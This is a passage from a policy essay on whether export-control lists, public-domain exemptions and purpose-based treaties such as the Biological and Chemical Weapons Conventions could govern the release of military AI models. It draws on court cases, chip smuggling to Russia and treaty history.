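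The contractor might have a stronger case if it relied on its documents. If a plan written before the tuning names both the command system and a civil ambulance service as customers, the model qualifies for release. A second developer could build a nearly identical model for the army alone and be refused, so developers would soon learn to name a civil customer in their plans.

The ground for general-purpose items gives the oddest result. It depends on whether the makers had in mind a particular product, such as the F/A-18 fighter, or a type of product, such as aircraft, and not on whether their customers were soldiers. A model tuned for army staff in general, with no equipment in mind, could therefore pass as general-purpose. On this reading, the American definition would control example B when it is tied to listed equipment, but not a stand-alone military chatbot like ChatBIT.

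An American rule of August 2026 resembles the Wassenaar note on converted civil planes. According to KPMG's *U.S. State Department removes certain survivability-enhanced aircraft* (2026), fitting some civil aircraft with equipment that helps them survive attack no longer makes them munitions. The rule also eases some controls on that equipment when it travels with the aircraft. The same approach is practical for a tuned model if the additions are in a separate file, as with LoRA. When tuning has changed all the weights, an exporter can still subtract the old weights from the new ones, but anyone who receives the whole tuned model also receives the additions.

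### Commercial electronics in Russian weapons

The encryption and satellite rules covered too much. The lists cover too few ordinary chips, most of which are on neither list because nobody designed them for weapons and they don't perform well enough to count as dual-use.

In *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence research group, reported on 27 Russian systems recovered in Ukraine, including missiles, drones and radios. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, most of them from American companies. Only about 80 kinds were subject to US export controls, so companies could legally sell more than four in five almost anywhere before the war. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, examined Iranian-made drones that Russia had used and found more than 500 components, about four-fifths of them from American companies.

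The Ukrainian government's totals are much larger. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's statement that Russia used 549 weapon systems containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components in one night's attack in October 2025. That is close to 190 per weapon. The figures can't be compared because Zelensky was counting individual parts, including Chinese ones, while the London researchers counted kinds of part. The Ukrainian total gives an idea of how much ordinary electronics a modern missile or drone contains, but it doesn't show how many of the parts were on a control list.

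After the 2022 invasion, American and European governments stopped relying on design and restricted exports to Russia of whole customs categories, such as processors and capacitors, regardless of the maker's intended use. They also restricted particular buyers. In November 2026 the EU tightened export restrictions on 15 more organizations linked to Russia's arms industry, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). China has added controls on parts that Russia uses in its Shahed-type attack drones, as The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026) reports, and Ukraine welcomed the move.

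These measures make the parts more expensive and slower to get, but they don't stop the trade. WorldECR, citing a briefing for the European Parliament, describes deliberately opaque chains of intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), a report from a small outlet, describes a drone brought down near Kyiv with American chips dated March 2026. If the report is right, the chips went from the factory to the battlefield in about eight months, four years after the bans began. The same outlet reports that the US has fined six companies a total of $5.6 million since January 2025 for exports to Russia.

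The lists applied the design test correctly when they treated these chips as civil goods, but the chips still ended up in missiles because weapons makers can do a great deal with good civil components. General models present the same problem, as DeepSeek's appearance in Chinese army tenders suggests. Governments have responded to the chip problem by controlling destinations and buyers, which depends on chips being physical objects that someone has to make, pack and ship. Smugglers have to get chips past customs for every missile, whereas a single copy of a model's weights can be duplicated for an entire army.

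### Updates that Russia blocked

A list also has to keep up with technology, and under Wassenaar's consensus rule Russia can block any new entry. According to SIPRI, the Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries since 2022, and Russia's veto is arguably the greatest difficulty facing such bodies. Members still agree on small updates, including removals. In 2025 they dropped some temperature sensors and underwater viewing systems that they thought no longer had military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

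Removing Russia is unrealistic because Russia would have to agree. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials had discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would work without it. Instead, governments have mostly adopted the blocked entries one by one. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries with national lists for emerging technologies, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, and notes that these lists can differ in wording and coverage. The Commission called the result an "incoherent patchwork". A company in a country with no control on an item could buy it from a stricter EU neighbour and export it from home.

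The Commission had no general power to write its own entries, because the common EU list exists to carry out international commitments. But on May 23, 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, which gave it the legal basis to list them for the whole EU. The new entries took effect on November 15 and include quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a second round took effect on November 20, 2026, extending the entries on chips and chipmaking equipment.

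Like Russia, the United States has been an obstacle. SIPRI reports that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar Arrangement meetings and sharply reduced their contact with foreign governments. The Arrangement's next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, but no statement of its results had appeared by December 5.

A Wassenaar entry for military AI models would need Russia's consent. Without it, governments could copy the EU's approach, which took almost six months to go from the member states' agreement to a binding rule, even though experts had discussed the items for years. By comparison, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after opening hosted access. Differing national lists are also a greater weakness for models than for chipmaking machines, since a developer in the country with the loosest list could post the weights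 for users in all the others.

### What lists do well

Defenders of the lists can point to the practical advantages of one shared text. Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the Wassenaar secretariat in *General Debate Statement*, calls the lists a public good that any country can use, member or not, and says they make it easier for governments to work with one another and with industry. SIPRI notes that proposals to replace the Arrangement and its sister bodies have gained little support. Even the blocked negotiations were of some use, because they included technical discussion of the controls on chips and quantum computers that governments later adopted.

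A list also lets exporters know in advance whether their products are controlled. A maker of artillery fuses does not have to guess what its customer intends, and an official does not have to prove that the customer is lying. The entry applies to friendly and hostile buyers alike, which makes it easier to argue that the control is not a trade weapon. Officials can also correct a list by adding or removing items. In 2025 the United States removed certain devices that protect satellite navigation from jamming because it had decided that they no longer gave a critical military advantage, according to Crowell & Moring's *Department of State Issues Final Rule Effective Sept 15 2025 Updating ITAR* (2025).

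Thomson Reuters' *U.S. State Department revises munitions list with targeted changes* (2025) explains that the same revision added the F-47, the next American fighter, so that parts specially designed for it would stay controlled once production began. Such parts are easy to classify and control. A wing section for the F-47 fits nothing else, so its design proves its purpose, and an inspector can compare it with a drawing. Few factories can make one, the only lawful customers are air forces, and refusing an export doesn't hurt airlines.

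Of the five example systems, only the vehicle detector (C) comes close to this, and only in some versions. A detector tuned to one missile's camera, and useless with any other, is much like the wing section. A detector that works on ordinary aerial photographs runs on any laptop and isn't tied to a weapon in that way.

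## Do export controls still apply once a model or design is published?

Even if officials agreed that the vehicle detector (C) was on a control list, its developer might escape the control by posting the file on a public website, because export controls generally exempt what anyone can already obtain. The exemption makes sense for a textbook or an old patent, since requiring a licence would not keep the information from foreign buyers. For a new model, the exemption makes the law circular, because publishing the model can remove it from the control that is supposed to govern whether it is published.

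### One note, several versions

The exemption for software is in the General Software Note of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022). Under the note, "the Lists do not control" software that shops sell to anyone without restriction, or software "in the public domain". As in the EU's list, the exemption for software sold in shops excludes encryption, but the public-domain exemption does not. Privacy International, a London campaign group, concluded that the note exempts open-source software. Its *Open-source software* explains that this is partly because governments consider whether they can effectively control an item's export before they list it.

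It is unclear whether the note applies to military software, but the plural "Lists" suggests that it does. The technology note just above it refers to "the Dual-Use List", so the drafters named one list when they meant one. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Munitions List is also an integral part of the whole, to be read together with the rest.

On the other hand, the note appears at the front of the Dual-Use List, and the general notes to the Munitions List have no equivalent. The Munitions List exempts published technology in ML22 but has no matching exemption for software in ML21. It would also be odd to control shop-bought encryption but not targeting software that someone had posted online. The second reading is probably closer to the drafters' intent, although the first fits the text better.

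The answer depends on national law, which varies. Global Affairs Canada's guide to the country's export controls keeps the plural wording, which leaves unclear whether the public-domain exemption for software extends to military goods. The EU's dual-use list, which the European Commission updated in 2025, removes that ambiguity because its note covers only "Categories 1 to 9 of this list", and military goods are on separate lists. Some dual-use software also stays controlled after publication, because the nuclear items in Category 0 have their own software note, which has no public-domain exemption.

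The EU's Common Military List (Council of the European Union, 2025) exempts published technology under ML22 but has no such exemption for software under ML21, so military software stays on the list after publication.

The UK government lists military source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as technology under ML22, and refers exporters to article 18 of the Export Control Order 2008 for exemptions. That article exempts technology in the public domain, so a published military program can be exempt from control as source code but still controlled in the compiled form that a computer runs.

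In the United States, the Commerce Department's export rules do not apply to published software, apart from some encryption software and, since 2020, some files for making guns. The State Department's munitions rules exempt information in the "public domain", but define that by a list of channels, which includes bookshops, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States and releases that a government agency has approved. Posting a file on the internet is not on the list.

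| Law | Published dual-use software | Published military software | Published military technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar text | Exempt | Unclear | Exempt |
| EU | Exempt, except nuclear | Controlled | Exempt |
| UK | Exempt, except nuclear | Controlled if compiled; source code counts as technology | Exempt |
| United States | Exempt, except some encryption and gun files | Exempt only by an accepted route | Exempt only by an accepted route |

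These differences make two earlier uncertainties more important. The first is whether weights are software or technology. The published detector would stay under control if a European official treated it as software under ML21.c, but publication would release the weights if the official treated them as technology. The second is whether an item is military or dual-use. Publishing the coding model (E) would end control if the model met the dual-use entry on intrusion tools, but not if it met the military entry on offensive cyber operations. EU law thus already contains a version of the proposal to keep general models open and withhold military ones, and it relies on the "specially designed" test to distinguish them.

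### Does the first posting need a licence?

The exemption covers software or technology that "has been made available". On a strict reading, it does not cover the first upload, because the item is still private at that point. The first person to post a listed item would therefore need an export licence, while anyone who copied it afterwards would not. The control would then punish the first poster without keeping the item from anyone.

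A Dutch case tested this reading with a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, submitted an article to the journal *Science* on how his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government told him he needed an export licence because the paper contained technology for a listed virus. He applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and published. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed that he had needed one. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015, but only because Fouchier's employer already had the licence and so had nothing to gain from the appeal. The EU exemption has the same wording for software, so the strict reading remains plausible there, though no higher court has confirmed it.

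The US State Department has changed its position on whether people need approval before publishing controlled technical data. Until 1984, a footnote in the munitions rules made anyone who wanted to publish responsible for getting approval. The department dropped it after government lawyers warned that it might violate the First Amendment. In June 2015 it proposed that technical data posted without authorization would not count as public domain. Many gun owners and researchers objected, and the department left the proposal out of its final changes the next year. It has nevertheless maintained in court that people need approval before they post controlled data online. An American developer would therefore be taking a serious legal risk by posting a listed military model without approval.

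### Do open weights with conditions count as public?

All of these exemptions depend on the definition of "in the public domain", which covers software that somebody has made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright restrictions do not disqualify software, so the phrase is much broader than in copyright law, where it means that nobody owns the work.

Weights under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek now uses, clearly count as published, because anyone may pass them on and the only condition is to keep the copyright notice. Weights that a developer gives only to approved applicants, as Park and colleagues plan to do with Salute-LLM, do not count as published if the recipients are not allowed to share them.

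It is harder to say whether a model counts as published when its licence restricts use. Meta bans military use of Llama 2 but lets people pass the model on, so its further dissemination is arguably unrestricted. A responsible AI licence goes further by requiring every copy to carry its list of prohibited uses, which is a condition on dissemination itself.

A developer could argue that the condition is just a copyright restriction, since the licence grants copyright permission in return for following its terms. But if copyright turns out not to protect weights, the condition rests on contract alone, and the exemption for copyright restrictions would not cover it. The problem is greater under British law, which disregards only restrictions that arise solely from copyright.

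The definition also doesn't specify who has to make the item available. After the first Llama leaked, anyone could download it, although Meta's terms still forbade passing it on. An official could treat the leaked file as public because anyone could get it, or as restricted because Meta had never released it publicly.

This creates a poor incentive, because a developer who bans military use is more likely to remain subject to export controls than one who publishes the same weights without conditions. Few officials would want to punish a developer for adding such a ban, and no prosecution seems to have tested this.

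### Encryption code in court

American courts first faced the circularity in the 1990s, while encryption software was still on the control lists. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining its method. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence.

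Bernstein sued in 1995, and the trial judge held that source code is speech. In May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed and found the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no court review if officials refused a license. The majority's decision covered only source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, and did not rule on compiled programs. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool for scrambling messages.

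That ruling is not a precedent, because the full appeals court agreed in September 1999 to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final decision on the constitutional question.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export his textbook chapter on paper, with the code printed in it, but needed a licence to export the same code electronically. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which communicates even though most people can't read it. The court also held that judges should weigh what the code does. It did not strike down the licence requirement, and it sent the case back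 because the rules had changed in the meantime.

*Junger* is still good law. It established that the government must justify restrictions on publishing source code, but left open how strong the justification must be when the code is dangerous to run.

### Gun files and the 2020 rule

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, raised the same issue with a gun design. In May 2013 it posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people could 3D-print mostly from plastic. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then wrote that the files might be controlled technical data and told the company to take them down while the company sought a ruling. The company complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

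Defense Distributed sued in 2015 and asked for permission to publish while the case went on. An appeals court refused in 2016, two to one. It reasoned that the company could publish later if it won, but nobody could undo the harm to national security if the government won after publication. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech. The dissenting judge thought the government was censoring domestic publication under a law about arms exports.

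In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states immediately sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change, then struck it down in November 2019 because the State Department had not properly explained its reversal.

In January 2020, the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's usual rule would have exempted posted gun files from control, so the department added an exception. A posted file stays under control if it is electronic, is ready to load into a machine such as a 3D printer, and will produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. States challenged this transfer too, but an appeals court ruled in 2021 that Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision.

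The exception shows that a government can write a rule that still applies after publication. It covers a narrow class and classifies a file by what it does, so an official doesn't need to know why the author made it. A model comes close to this description only if it can run in a weapon without further work, like a detector tuned to one missile's camera. The language models (A and B) don't come close because they produce text, and the coding model (E) doesn't because it would need someone to direct it.

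The rule has been less effective at keeping files from people. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun made largely from 3D-printed parts, and resistance fighters in Myanmar have since built and used it. The American rule could not stop someone in Germany from publishing the plans or retrieve them afterward. The same would be true of a military model published in a country with looser rules.

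### Are model weights speech?

The debate now concerns model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The withdrawn *Bernstein* ruling suggests that these protections would be narrow criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge.

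Those who think weights are speech can build on the encryption cases. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and improve them, much as programmers share source code. Developers also do a kind of editing when they choose the training data and decide how a model should answer. In 2001 another appeals court held that even compiled code can be speech. The case concerned a program that unlocked DVDs, and the court still upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did.

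The argument against treating weights as speech is that nobody reads them. The court in *Junger* compared source code to a musical score because trained people can follow it, but a file of eight billion numbers, printed at 5,000 to the page, would fill 1.6 million pages and tell a reader almost nothing. Nobody chose any of those numbers to express an idea. Weights, like encryption code, also do things when a computer runs them, and the encryption courts treated that as a reason to allow more regulation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against a chatbot company, to hold that a chatbot's answers are speech. That ruling concerned output, and a court could reach a different conclusion about weights.

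The claim that publishing weights has some First Amendment protection seems more likely to succeed than the stronger claim that the government can never require a licence. Every appeals court that protected code under the First Amendment also considered what the code does.

The form of the rule would matter a great deal because American courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its subject. A test that classified the tuned model (B) as military because its training text was about artillery, but left alone a model tuned on cookery, would come close to doing that. A test of what the model can do would be easier to defend as a rule about function. Training data is the easiest way to prove a military purpose, but relying on it would also cause a government the most constitutional trouble.

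### Where controls can still work

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and Khawam concludes from this that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, which covered foreign persons both inside and outside the United States, used one such chokepoint. It would not have worked on an open-weight model, because the Commerce Department's rules, including those on end use and end user, do not apply to published software. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that a January 2025 US rule also excluded models with published weights.

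The legal basis for export controls is uncertain even for closed models. In advisory opinions from 2009 onward, the department said that letting a foreign customer run software on an American server does not by itself export the software, because the customer never receives it.

A government could also act just before publication by requiring a licence to post the weights. This is its last chance to keep the model private, but also the point at which the constitutional objections are strongest. Just Security, an American law and policy forum, published an argument that controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. The objection is sound for general-purpose models, whose value depends on many unknown people using them, but weaker for a detector built for one weapon,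 which has few legitimate users.

After a model is published, governments can still restrict the hardware needed to run it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 needs 671 gigabytes of memory, or at least nine Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Chip controls can therefore slow an army that has already downloaded the model. But an eight-billion-parameter model such as Salute-LLM needs only about eight gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, and most vehicle detectors are smaller still. The models most clearly specialized for military use often need the least hardware.

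Governments can also control skilled help, which American law already treats separately from information. Under the State Department's rules, an American who helps a foreign army design or use a listed weapon needs approval even if the work uses only public-domain information. An American company that tuned published weights to run a foreign army's fire-control system would need approval, even though anyone could download those weights. The rule works because the company has a known customer, a contract and staff who can be prosecuted. It does not cover an army whose own engineers can do the tuning, as the makers of ChatBIT did.

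## How does the Biological Weapons Convention judge by purpose, and where has that failed?

An export list can miss a new item, and in many countries publishing an item takes it off the list. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoids both problems because it has no list. It bans biological agents based on their holders' purpose, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. By February 2026, 189 states had joined the treaty, according to *Biological Weapons* (2026) from the Lieber Institute at West Point.

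### What Article I bans

The first part of Article I bars states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins (poisons made by living things) in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes testing masks and detectors. The second part covers bombs, sprayers and other hardware "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes". The test is therefore purpose for germs and toxins but design for hardware, and the design test raises the same difficulties as "specially designed" in the Wassenaar lists.

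An outsider can check a claimed purpose against the types and quantities of agents held. A clinic that treats muscle spasms with botulinum toxin can justify a few vials, but a depot can't justify barrels of it as medical supplies, because no clinic could use that much. A hospital laboratory can explain samples of the diseases its patients may have, but it would struggle to explain a collection of wheat diseases. The same samples can also go from lawful to banned if a vaccine project ends and an army takes over the building to make weapons.

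The first part of Article I applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it also covers agents that nobody has made yet. A document from the BWC Review Conference (2011) repeats the members' earlier declaration that the treaty covers everything "naturally or artificially created or altered". In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue that the treaty therefore already covers gene drives, which are engineered genes that spread through a wild population, and pathogens designed with AI. A treaty that listed the banned agents would have needed an amendment to cover each of these.

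Even so, states have disagreed about what counts as a biological agent. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on Cuban farms from an aircraft. Bijl and colleagues report that Denmark and the Netherlands then took the position that the treaty does not cover insects.

### The chemical treaty's lists and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also judges toxic chemicals by purpose, and it adds lists and inspections. Under the text published by the OPCW, the agency that carries out the treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities "consistent with such purposes". The biological treaty differs slightly in requiring only that a justification exist.

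| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Preventing disease, protection, other peaceful purposes | Civil uses, protection, military uses that don't rely on toxicity, law enforcement |
| Lists | None | Three, to direct declarations and inspections |
| Checking | Annual declarations, which many states skip; complaints to the UN Security Council | Compulsory declarations, routine inspections, inspections on demand |

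The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, even if it isn't on the treaty's lists. The lists identify the chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must monitor. Chlorine isn't listed because cities purify drinking water with it, but OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped it on the town of Saraqib in 2018. If the treaty banned only listed chemicals, it would have to either ban chlorine everywhere or allow it as a weapon.

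The treaty also puts numbers on "quantities" in some places. Its definition of a weapons production facility covers plants that make certain unlisted chemicals for which a country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. It exempts plants with a capacity below one tonne, and some plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3% of the output. An inspector can apply these rules without knowing what the plant's owner intends.

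The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection system has produced results that the biological treaty cannot match. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

### Secrecy and exchange

Two other articles of the Biological Weapons Convention can conflict. Article III forbids states to transfer biological agents for weapons or to help anyone make such weapons. Article X commits states to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The same shipment can fall under both, since a fermenter that grows vaccine bacteria can also grow bacteria for a weapon.

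The treaty does not settle which article prevails. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues point out that each state decides for itself what Article X covers and what complies with it. Article III depends on national decisions too. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) explains that states carry it out through export controls, with help from the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries that maintains common lists of germs, toxins and equipment. The treaty itself has no list, but in practice it relies on these lists when something crosses a border. The Dutch licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper came from this system, although vaccine researchers elsewhere could have described the same paper as peaceful exchange.

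States were still arguing about transfers in August 2026. Exporting countries wanted to keep the final say over them, and importing countries wanted to stop refusals, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), an observer's daily account of the talks in Geneva. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls the issue "deeply contested".

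People disagree about open and closed AI models in much the same way. Those who publish weights emphasize the benefits to poorer countries and small laboratories, which is the argument behind Article X, while those who withhold weights share the concerns behind Article III.

### Weapons work disguised as civil work

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it on a large scale. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but it also employed thousands of people to develop weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat.

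Foreign governments suspected that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons but could not prove it until scientists defected. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat's sites in January 1991, their hosts described the work as medical or defensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign visitors. The criterion was clear enough, because no one could have defended the programme as peaceful. But the Soviet government lied about what it was doing, and the equipment was consistent with its medical or defensive explanation.

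In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors disproved a civil explanation. Iraq had signed the biological treaty but did not ratify it until 1991, when the UN Security Council required it to after the Gulf War. It denied having made biological weapons and said that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. UN inspectors then found from foreign suppliers' records that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing agents for weapons, and the inspectors had Al Hakam destroyed the next year.

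In Iraq, inspectors applied the reasoning of Article I to a quantity of material that the claimed purpose could not explain. But they could demand documents and enter buildings because Iraq had lost a war. Ordinary members of the treaty do not have to accept such inspections.

### A purpose that experts disputed

On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a small Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. A Pentagon team had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts and used it to make harmless bacteria, to find out whether terrorists could build one unnoticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified germ that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

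The US government called these projects defensive. Few disputed the facts, but critics and officials could read Article I differently. Its first part permits protective work with germs, but its second part, on weapons and equipment, does not mention protection. Critics argued that a germ bomb is a weapon no matter who builds it or why. American officials could answer that a copy built for testing is not "designed" for hostile purposes. Government lawyers had disagreed about the bomb tests, and the United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations, which made the defensive explanation harder to believe.

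AI developers do something similar when they assess a model's risks. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology, to see what an outsider could do with the weights. Someone who found that version without the company's documents would have reason to suspect it was made to cause harm.

### No means of checking

When Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in the 1960s, it considered verification technically impossible, according to a comment on the forum post *Lessons for AI governance from the Biological Weapons Convention*. After the Soviet programme came to light, governments tried to add verification. In 1991 they asked a group of experts to study possible measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and from 1995 they negotiated a binding protocol on declarations, visits and investigations.

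Negotiators in the BWC Ad Hoc Group disagreed about whether they were allowed to define the treaty's terms. Some argued that any definition of the words in Article I would in effect amend the treaty, while others considered definitions "indispensable" for verification. Both positions had merit. Article I covers future agents because its wording is broad, but inspectors need narrower terms to know what to look for.

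In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, since so much equipment has civil uses, and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. The builders of the Nevada project reportedly completed it without attracting attention, which gives the first argument some support. That December, the treaty's review conference broke up without agreement, although its president estimated that the final declaration was 95% ready.

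The lack of a body to check compliance also harms countries that are falsely accused. In 2022 Russia claimed that laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons with American support, and used the treaty's complaint procedure to take the matter to the Security Council. The Lieber Institute calls the claim false, and Bijl and colleagues report that other countries on the Council accused Russia of spreading disinformation. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. Ukraine got no neutral finding that could have cleared it, and Russia could keep repeating the accusation.

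A working group has been trying since 2023 to strengthen the treaty, including its compliance provisions. Its ninth session, in August 2026, ended with only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). UN staff calculated that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft final report. Progress on the compliance section came after a Dutch diplomat borrowed language from Article I to describe what future talks on verification might cover. The agreed text therefore mostly sets out what to discuss, and inspections are still a long way off.

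The group works by consensus, and agreement on individual paragraphs binds nobody unless the whole report passes. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". The last session opened on December 7, 2026, with five working days to finish. That day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

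Some officials hope that AI can do the checking. Smith and colleagues describe such ideas as largely untested and sometimes politically contentious.

### Gaps in the chemical treaty

The chemical treaty has inspectors, but it has had trouble with both its list of permitted purposes and its lists of chemicals.

A list of permitted purposes can be as hard to keep up to date as a list of banned items. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, mainly so that police can use tear gas. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic gas, and about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia could call this law enforcement, and other governments feared that the exception would let states develop a new class of weapons that knock people out. It took members until December 2021 to decide, by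 85 votes to 10 with many abstentions, that spraying such chemicals is not consistent with law enforcement. The ten countries that voted against may not feel bound by the decision.

The lists of chemicals did not change between 1997 and 2020, although published accounts had long described Novichok, a family of Soviet nerve agents that the lists omitted. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. In June the same chemical poisoned two more people, one of whom died.

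In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents to the list with the strictest controls. Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, reports that Russia first objected, then agreed after the others accepted its proposal to add further chemicals. Novichok agents were already illegal, although Kimball's title suggests otherwise, because the criterion banned any toxic chemical held for murder. Listing them made them subject to declarations and inspections, as Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* explains.

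The new entries took effect on June 7, 2020. In August somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW identified a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, points out the limits of using lists to carry out a general ban and recommends that the members reaffirm and clarify the criterion at their 2023 review conference. That conference ended without an agreed final document.

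### From a laboratory to a published model

Neither treaty covers AI models as such. A language model is not a germ or a chemical, so Article I does not ban one that could help somebody design a germ. Article III, however, would forbid a state to give such a model to another country's weapons programme. CFG's policy brief *Double-edged tech* says it is unclear whether these treaties could be used to assess what an advanced general-purpose system can do. A government could still borrow the criterion and ban publication of any model that has no justification for peaceful purposes.

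A release policy that judged by purpose would first have to decide which purposes count as peaceful. The Biological Weapons Convention could leave this vague because nearly everybody agreed that germ warfare was wrong, but military AI is lawful, and armies use it for payroll and missile defence as well as attack. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concludes that a total ban on military uses is probably infeasible. Withholding military models from release is a more modest proposal, since armies could still use them privately. But somebody would still have to decide whether a model that detects incoming missiles is "protective", and whether that is a reason to publish it.

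An article from the Hoover Institution contrasts AI with chemical agents, which governments could "clearly" identify and ban. The contrast is too sharp, since the chemical treaty also has to deal with ordinary civil products such as chlorine. There is a better argument in the forum discussion of the biological treaty, where the original poster considered an "AI weapon" too hard to define for a complete ban, and a reader replied that systems designed to find and destroy targets by themselves are a clear case. That is true of the finished weapon, but the model inside it may be an ordinary image detector.

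The larger difference is in the evidence of purpose. A laboratory has a director, a budget, a storeroom and a supplier who keeps invoices, so inspectors can ask what the work is for, compare the answer with the stock, and return six months later. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no single holder to question, because thousands of people have copies. They use them for different purposes, most of which don't exist yet on the day of release.

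The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives an example from biology. Developers left dangerous viral sequences out of a model's training data, and other people later fine-tuned the published model on those sequences. These people had beneficial aims, but someone with harmful aims could have done the same. Nobody could have predicted either use from the original developers' purpose.

The difference in wording between the two treaties therefore matters. A rule modelled on the chemical treaty would depend on what somebody "intended", and for a published model it is unclear whose intention should count. A rule modelled on the biological treaty would depend on whether any peaceful purpose justifies publishing this kind of model, which an official can at least try to judge on the day of release from the model itself and the developer's explanation.

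### What could stand in for "types and quantities"?

For AI, a reasonable equivalent of "type" is what the model does. An examiner can look at a detector's categories or test a language model, then compare the findings with the developer's claimed purpose.

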